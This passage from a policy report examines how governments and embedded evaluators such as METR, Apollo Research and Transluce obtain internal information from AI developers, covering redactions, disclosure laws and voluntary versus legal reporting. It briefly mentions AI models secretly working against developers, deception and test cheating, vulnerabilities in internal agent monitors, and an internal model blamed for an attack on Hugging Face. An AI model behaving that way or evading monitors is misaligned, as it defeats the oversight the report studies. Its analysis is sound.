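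Anthropic has a more commercial relationship with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reported that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture could find it awkward to criticise a company whose products its clients use. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, but admits that nobody has settled how to fund this work or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

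### OpenAI's narrower pilots

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has a specific task and gets the access OpenAI thinks the task requires.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, records of flagged behaviour, researchers |
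| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal activity |

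Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December and can read models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI approves each reviewer and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It supplies computing power, devices and desks but does not pay Transluce. Transluce describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

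OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of any non-public information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before outside assessors published them. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

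The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. OpenAI attributed most of the July attack on Hugging Face to this kind of model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in December, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it could not tell the public.

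Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against the hearsay that weakened the State Department advisers' interviews, but it gives management some control over what employees can reveal. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

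Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI intends to keep Altman's promise.

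### What reviewers learned from internal information

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's internal material for about a year before the October announcement. One of its most useful findings came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

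The public sentence was defensible, but it did not show that the judgment was a close one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An official with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this. Testing the released model would not have settled the question either, because the answer depended on how fast Anthropic's research was progressing.

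METR investigated that question further between 12 August and 29 October. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores came from an index that combines many tests into one measure of ability, and covered both released and unreleased models.

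METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the central estimate, a year of work at Anthropic now produces the progress that used to take:

1.9 × 12 ≈ 23 months

The interval runs from 18 months to almost 34. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said this last difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The reviewers guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. They were more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

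The reviewers did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Much of their evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller or larger in work without them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted could also be interpreted in several ways, and the company's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

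Inside access also lets reviewers attack defences that outsiders never encounter. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* lists an October report of similar results from three weeks at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. These monitors don't protect the public product, so a government could hardly find out any other way whether a developer would notice a misbehaving agent.

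Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Redactions

Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, but the removal leaves readers with little means of checking METR's conclusion.

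For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The terms it announced in October for the six reviewers are much narrower, allowing redactions only in certain categories. METR's next reports should show whether this makes much difference. Anthropic can still redact details of model design, a category that a company could interpret quite broadly.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures protect readers against the worst kind of selective redaction, in which a company secretly removes the alarming parts of a report, but they do not help other scientists repeat the analysis.

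Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the field is not ready to rely on private verdicts. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so two honest reviewers could see the same files and disagree. Readers can trust a financial auditor's signature partly because accounting rules are public and long established. METR's reviewers are still developing their rules, so their reasoning needs more outside scrutiny than a financial auditor's does.

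### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the METR team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Their daily work may be similar, since both work on site, read internal documents and can ask an employee to explain something that looks odd.

Bank examiners have far more power than METR. In the United States, federal examiners of national banks can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can fine the bank, order it to change its practices or remove its executives. METR can publish a critical report and hope that embarrassment pushes the company to change. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but those terms gave METR no legal right to stay.

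Anthropic also chose its own reviewer, METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner. The two organisations come from the same small community. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify many people with such ties. Stricter rules are possible, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but few people without these ties currently know how to do this work.

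METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed Anthropic's own warning threshold. In a review dated May 2026, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic planned changes to the public version. Still, METR needs access to do its most interesting research, and the fear of losing that access probably sometimes affects how hard its staff push.

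The team is also small. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about 27 weeks of one person's time, for a question on which much of Anthropic's risk assessment depends. Six reviewers can do more, but they also have to cover incidents and safety practices.

Bank supervision can also fail. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had the power to act but used it too slowly. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings from the public, whereas METR publishes what it can. But the bank model's decisive advantage for a government is that the regulator sees everything the examiner sees.

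### What reaches governments

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's acceleration report. Anthropic declined on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive. Byrne replied the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is strong, because Parliament does not compete with Anthropic and a reading room would remove most of the risk of a leak.

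Governments with legal powers might do better. The EU AI Office has already asked developers about outside evaluation, and a further request could cover an unredacted METR report. The Federal Trade Commission could try to subpoena one. In both cases, the regulator's job would be easier because embedded reviewers had already compiled scattered internal data into a document it could request by name.

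There is no public sign that the reviewers themselves may pass confidential findings to a government. Under Transluce's published process, disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. METR advises the EU AI Office, works with UK AISI and belongs to a NIST consortium, and its president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate in September about AI agent incidents. Officials can therefore benefit from METR's general expertise, but that is different from learning what a reviewer saw at Anthropic. A reviewer who broke confidentiality to report a danger might also lack protection, because California's whistleblower clause covers certain employees of the developer, and METR's staff are not employed by the developer.

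Reviewers who hold such information become targets for spies. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in March 2026, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. Working on the host's laptops should reduce this risk, but it also lets the host control the equipment.

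Governments will also learn little about theft from the announced assessments. OpenAI's first phase concerns alignment and safeguards, and METR's main subject is loss of control. None of the assessors is publicly known to have staff with security clearances for this work. Without clearances, they could not compare a developer's defences with classified intelligence about the spies trying to get in, or judge whether an internal model's answers about a warhead were right, even if they found those answers in the logs. Government testers can call on specialists who could judge those answers, but their agreements give them no known right to read the logs.

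## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see logs and messages that most governments have never had, but the reviewers have little power to act on what they see. Many of the other cases have the same mismatch between knowledge and power.

| Case | Who got access | To what | On what authority | What it enabled | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
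| State Department interviews | Gladstone AI, a contractor | Employees' accounts | A government contract and the employees' consent | Warnings about weak security and gamed tests | Speakers' names and the records needed to check them |
| Defense Production Act reports | US Commerce Department | Answers about training, tests and security | An executive order under an existing statute | One confirmed compulsory survey | Whether the answers were accurate |
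| UK testing | UK AISI | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | Non-binding agreements | Comparable tests of rival companies' models | Most security information and plans for new models |
| US testing | CAISI and specialist agencies | Unreleased models, sometimes in classified settings | Voluntary agreements | Repair of two flaws in ChatGPT agent | Possibly models that companies use only internally |
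| Disclosure laws | California, the EU and, from 2027, New York | Safety frameworks, incident reports and, in the EU, models on demand | Statutes | Formal EU questions about security | Many smaller incidents and perhaps internal tests |
| Order against Anthropic | White House, Commerce Department and NSA | Company briefings, Amazon's findings and use of Mythos | Consent, then export-control powers | Removal of two models for almost three weeks | How much ability the bypass released |
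| Review before release | NSA and other agencies | The strongest models, for up to 30 days | A voluntary framework, with export controls in the background | A staged launch of GPT-5.6 | From the public, the rules and the results |
| Incidents and cryptographic findings | NSA, FTC, EU AI Office and others | Companies' accounts and, for the FTC, records | Mostly the companies' choice, plus subpoenas | A faster move to new cryptography | When some companies first knew |
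| Embedded reviewers | METR and three other groups | Internal models, records and staff | Agreements with the developers | An estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing | From governments, the redacted evidence |

### Whether a developer can refuse

A developer can turn away UK AISI, CAISI or an embedded reviewer without breaking any known law. Meta has no public agreement with CAISI, and Anthropic reportedly launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it. Developers cannot lawfully ignore a subpoena or a formal decision from the European Commission, although they can interpret a reporting duty narrowly.

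The American pre-release review falls somewhere between the two. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a company labelled a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. Each company also has to negotiate its own terms because the industry has no common standard. This describes Anthropic's position in June 2026 well. But while threatening a company gets it to negotiate, it does much less to make the company volunteer information that officials don't know to ask for.

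A developer's consent isn't always enough to give a government access. American officials asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until the US government had finished with them. Employees can also talk without their managers' consent, as some of Gladstone's sources did.

### Whether anyone can check the claims

Governments can check claims about a model's abilities much better than claims about a company's security. CAISI built a working attack, which persuaded OpenAI's engineers that two flaws mattered. Nothing in the public record suggests that any government has tested a frontier developer's defences against theft in the same way. Officials have mostly had to rely on the companies' own descriptions.

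Experience in other industries gives good reason to distrust such descriptions. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examines how American regulators enforce security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Under HIPAA, the law that protects medical records, the health department at first relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

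The Pentagon had a similar experience with contractors that vouched for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found contractors without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now have to pass an independent assessment to win work. Frontier developers employ far better engineers than a small clinic does, so their own accounts may be more accurate. But the clinics and contractors fell short even though they had binding duties, which makes unchecked voluntary accounts look even less reliable.

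On-site access does not guarantee an adequate check. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

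### Whether the information arrives in time

Information is timely if it arrives before somebody has to make a decision, so the same delay can do much more harm in some cases than in others. The NSA heard about the cryptographic findings months before the public did, while the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, so there was time to write guidance. OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over, too late for a report to a government to prevent it.

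Most pre-release testing starts when a model is nearly ready for sale. This timing suits a government that wants to warn banks and hospitals about new hacking abilities, but it is too late for dangers from the developer's internal use of the model. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use but may arrive months after a problem arises, while embedded reviewers could notice it the same week. For that reason, Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents.

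Interviews are unusual because they can be useful even when they are slow. Gladstone took thirteen months to finish its study, yet some insiders it later spoke to accurately described where AI coding was heading. A government may learn more about next year's models from slow interviews than from quick tests of current ones.

### Whether the recipient can act

The bodies that know the most about AI models have mostly not been the ones with power over them. UK AISI has excellent information about what models can do but no say over their release. METR has seen evidence which Anthropic withheld from the chair of a British parliamentary committee, but its main way to apply pressure is to publish a critical report. The US Commerce Department took two models off the market in an afternoon, on evidence that it has never published and that at least one outside expert found weak.

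The cryptographic findings are the best exception. The NSA had the mathematicians to understand them and the authority to tell operators of sensitive government systems what to do. The European Commission may become another, since it can demand information, examine a model and order its withdrawal. But for now the safety unit in its AI Office has only a few dozen staff, and the office has no weapons secrets of its own.

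Most other governments are further behind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. This method would miss a secret arrangement between a company and an intelligence service. Still, a developer that wanted to warn a foreign government about an escaped model might often struggle to find the right person to contact.

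### What developers promise and what they do

Several research groups have tried to measure voluntary disclosure across the industry. Their results are useful, but they reflect promises and public evidence more than what governments receive.

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. One commitment was to share information, including with governments, about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December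 2024.

The 16 companies' average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed on sharing information with government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI. All 16 companies belonged to the institute's research consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that they shared non-public information through it.

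A company that briefed officials in confidence would have scored zero, so the true figure may have been higher. Google failed this item even though Google DeepMind had reportedly given UK AISI some early access by April 2024. By the same rule, Google and Microsoft would have passed after signing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, which would bring the total to at least four of the 16. That is progress, but it came almost three years after the original promise.

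Companies scored even lower on security than on most other subjects. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 per cent, and the scores it describes for individual companies fit the lower one. Companies have some good reason to keep security details secret, so a zero does not mean that a company left its weights unprotected.

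*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* looks at written promises instead of conduct. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI rated twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, and the median overall score was 18 per cent. One criterion covers sharing information with other companies and governments. On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90 per cent, Amazon 75, Google DeepMind 50 and OpenAI 10. Seven of the twelve scored 25 or less.

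OpenAI was one of only two companies that demonstrably shared information with the US government, yet it had promised almost nothing in its framework. Written promises are evidently a poor guide to what a company does in a given year. They matter more when a company wants to stop sharing, because one that never promised to share can stop without breaking its word.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August its framework said only that it "may notify" them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions to check how often the companies' own explanations disclosed such changes. The explanations did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the material changes, and 30 per cent were not mentioned even vaguely. Three-quarters of the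 changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to announce these than changes that strengthened one.

A language model did the first round of coding for that study, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. California makes large developers justify material changes to their frameworks, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send updates to the AI Office. Zhu notes that neither rule requires a list of every changed commitment. An official who relies on a promise to notify should therefore compare the old and new texts, which software can do in seconds. This recommendation depends less on the exact percentages.

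#### Later ratings

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed whether AI companies had promised to tell a government when a model crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic had promised to notify a relevant US agency if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to" share information about a serious unmitigated risk. The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

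The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) followed in July and covers evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and the other six a D+ or lower. These grades can easily mislead, because only one of the category's ten indicators covers incident reports and notices to governments. Others cover matters such as whether a company publishes its models' instructions and how it lobbies.

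The index still urged OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Such surveys tend to collect the most information from companies that already disclose a lot.

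### What silence tells a government

None of these studies shows an official what it means when a developer reports nothing. A simple calculation helps, though the numbers below are illustrative and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that 20 per cent of new models are dangerous in some way a government would want to know about. The developer of a dangerous model notices the danger 90 per cent of the time, and when it does, it tells the government 70 per cent of the time. Developers never raise false alarms.

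Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous. Developers notice the danger in 180 of them and report 126:

200 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 126

The government therefore hears nothing about the other 74 dangerous models, and nothing about the 800 safe ones. If a developer is silent, the chance that its model is dangerous is:

74 ÷ (74 + 800) ≈ 8.5 per cent

Silence has lowered the risk from 20 per cent, but by less than an official might hope. If developers reported every danger they noticed, only the 20 unnoticed cases would remain:

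20 ÷ (20 + 800) ≈ 2.4 per cent

A company's silence is much stronger evidence that it has nothing to report when reporting is certain. A legal duty would not make reporting certain, since companies sometimes break the law or interpret it loosely.

The sum leaves out several things that could matter more than the exact inputs. It treats every danger as equally likely to reach the government, though a company may be most reluctant to report the most embarrassing ones. It also assumes that a reporting duty has no effect on how hard developers look. If fear of having to report made them less curious, and they noticed only 70 per cent of dangers, certain reporting would leave 60 silent dangerous models:

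60 ÷ (60 + 800) ≈ 7.0 per cent

A duty to report would lose most of its benefit without a duty to test, because companies would have a reason not to look for problems.

The calculation also covers only models that the government knows about. Nobody can infer anything from silence about a model they don't know exists. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack only afterwards.

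### The case for voluntary access

The best argument for voluntary access is that legislators can't write a law about a danger nobody has thought of. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the large developers' industry association, describes informal, ongoing briefings in which a company might tell officials about a new capability or early test results. An engineer can share this by phone before anyone has decided whether it counts as an "incident".

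The cryptographic findings strongly support this argument because the companies told the US government about them even though no incident-reporting law clearly covered them. UK AISI's access also deepened greatly in about a year, and a statute written in 2024 would probably have required much less.

The other main advantage is candour. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. Researchers who can fix a flaw together with a tester have less reason to consult a lawyer first. A counterargument is that a well-designed reporting system may protect companies in court. A representative of the Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that companies which learned from reported incidents would have documents to prove they had acted responsibly.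 That would not reassure a company that had read the warnings and carried on without fixing its problems.

The cases give less support to the idea that voluntary sharing rests on goodwill. In June 2026, Anthropic promised earlier access to its models while the government was keeping two of its products offline. By the time the companies briefed the NSA on cryptography, every developer knew what had happened to Anthropic. Their openness may have been sincere, but the cases since June can't show how much the companies would share if the government made no threats.

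### The case for legal duties

A legal duty applies even to the companies with the most to hide. Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice but still has to obey the AI Act. A duty also protects conscientious developers from rivals that save time by skipping tests and saying nothing. Under a voluntary system, a company that discloses a weakness gets bad publicity and can lose customers to a competitor that may have the same weakness but hasn't disclosed it.

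The EU's August 2026 questions about theft are the best evidence so far for compulsion, because they covered a subject that the voluntary agreements seem to leave out. The Commission has not published the answers, so their quality is unknown.

Supporters also argue that a legal duty remains in force after a change of mind. This is true when a company changes its mind, but not always when a government does. The voluntary agreements of August 2024 lasted longer than President Biden's compulsory reporting, which was based on an executive order rather than a new statute. A legal duty also cannot speed up reporting when a company has not yet noticed an attack, as happened in July.

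Under an informal system backed by threats, companies can lose the freedom that is supposed to make them candid without gaining the protections of a law. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in the American order with the EU's powers, which have a published legal basis. The comparison favours the EU on this point, although the Americans gained access to the models faster.

### Proposals that combine the two

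Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to improve security at frontier developers, from regulation to voluntary cooperation. Their ratings are informed judgements based on other industries and 17 interviews, not measurements.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
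| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The largest gap in the nine cases is the shortage of verified security information, and only the enforced standards would fill it. Developers would report serious breaches within 72 hours and send a report on their security every quarter. Inspectors would visit, and hackers from the NSA or CISA could attack the company's systems to test them. Penalties for the worst failures would start at $10 million, with further fines for each day the problem continued, and the regulator could halt training.

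The plan would make CAISI the regulator, which seems a mistake. CAISI would need many times its present budget, and developers might stop treating its testers as colleagues. Congress could instead have CAISI keep testing models and assign inspections to another agency, much as American pilots report safety problems to NASA rather than to their regulator. The plan also sorts companies by training compute, a measure with known weaknesses, and puts the strictest tier above 10^26 operations.

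Authorisation for federal sales could start through purchasing rules, without Congress. It would not cover developers that don't sell to the government, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a company may put its principles ahead of a contract. Industry certification is the weakest of the three formal schemes. Mitch and colleagues found that even industry-run standards for electricity and payment cards depended on government-authorised powers.

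The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes smaller changes to Executive Order 14409 that would add an outside check on the NSA director's decisions about covered models. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for funding. Agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access.

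Both changes are worth making and could be made soon. Published criteria would show companies outside the first group of partners how to qualify. Assessors could catch technical errors before the government delayed a launch. But the assessors would depend on the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Federation of American Scientists also leaves the framework voluntary, so a developer could still decline. The review would still reveal little about the company's security.

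OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law has a different weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, found that the blueprint explains how federal rules would override state laws in much more detail than how anyone would measure risks, set thresholds or choose assessors. If Congress overrode state laws before settling those questions, the country could lose California's reports with nothing to replace them.

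Embedded reviewers could supply some of the missing checks. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter and, as the practice matures, a way to take serious unresolved concerns to a government body. They also point to Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent auditor check every year that they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. An auditor with a legal right to enter and a duty to report grave dangers would have much of METR's knowledge without depending so heavily on the developer's cooperation.

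The illustrative calculation suggests why outside checks and reporting duties should be combined. Under voluntary reporting, if independent testers found half of the dangerous models that developers had missed or not reported, the share of unflagged models that were dangerous would fall from 8.5 to 4.4 per cent. If developers also reported everything they noticed, it would fall to 1.2 per cent.
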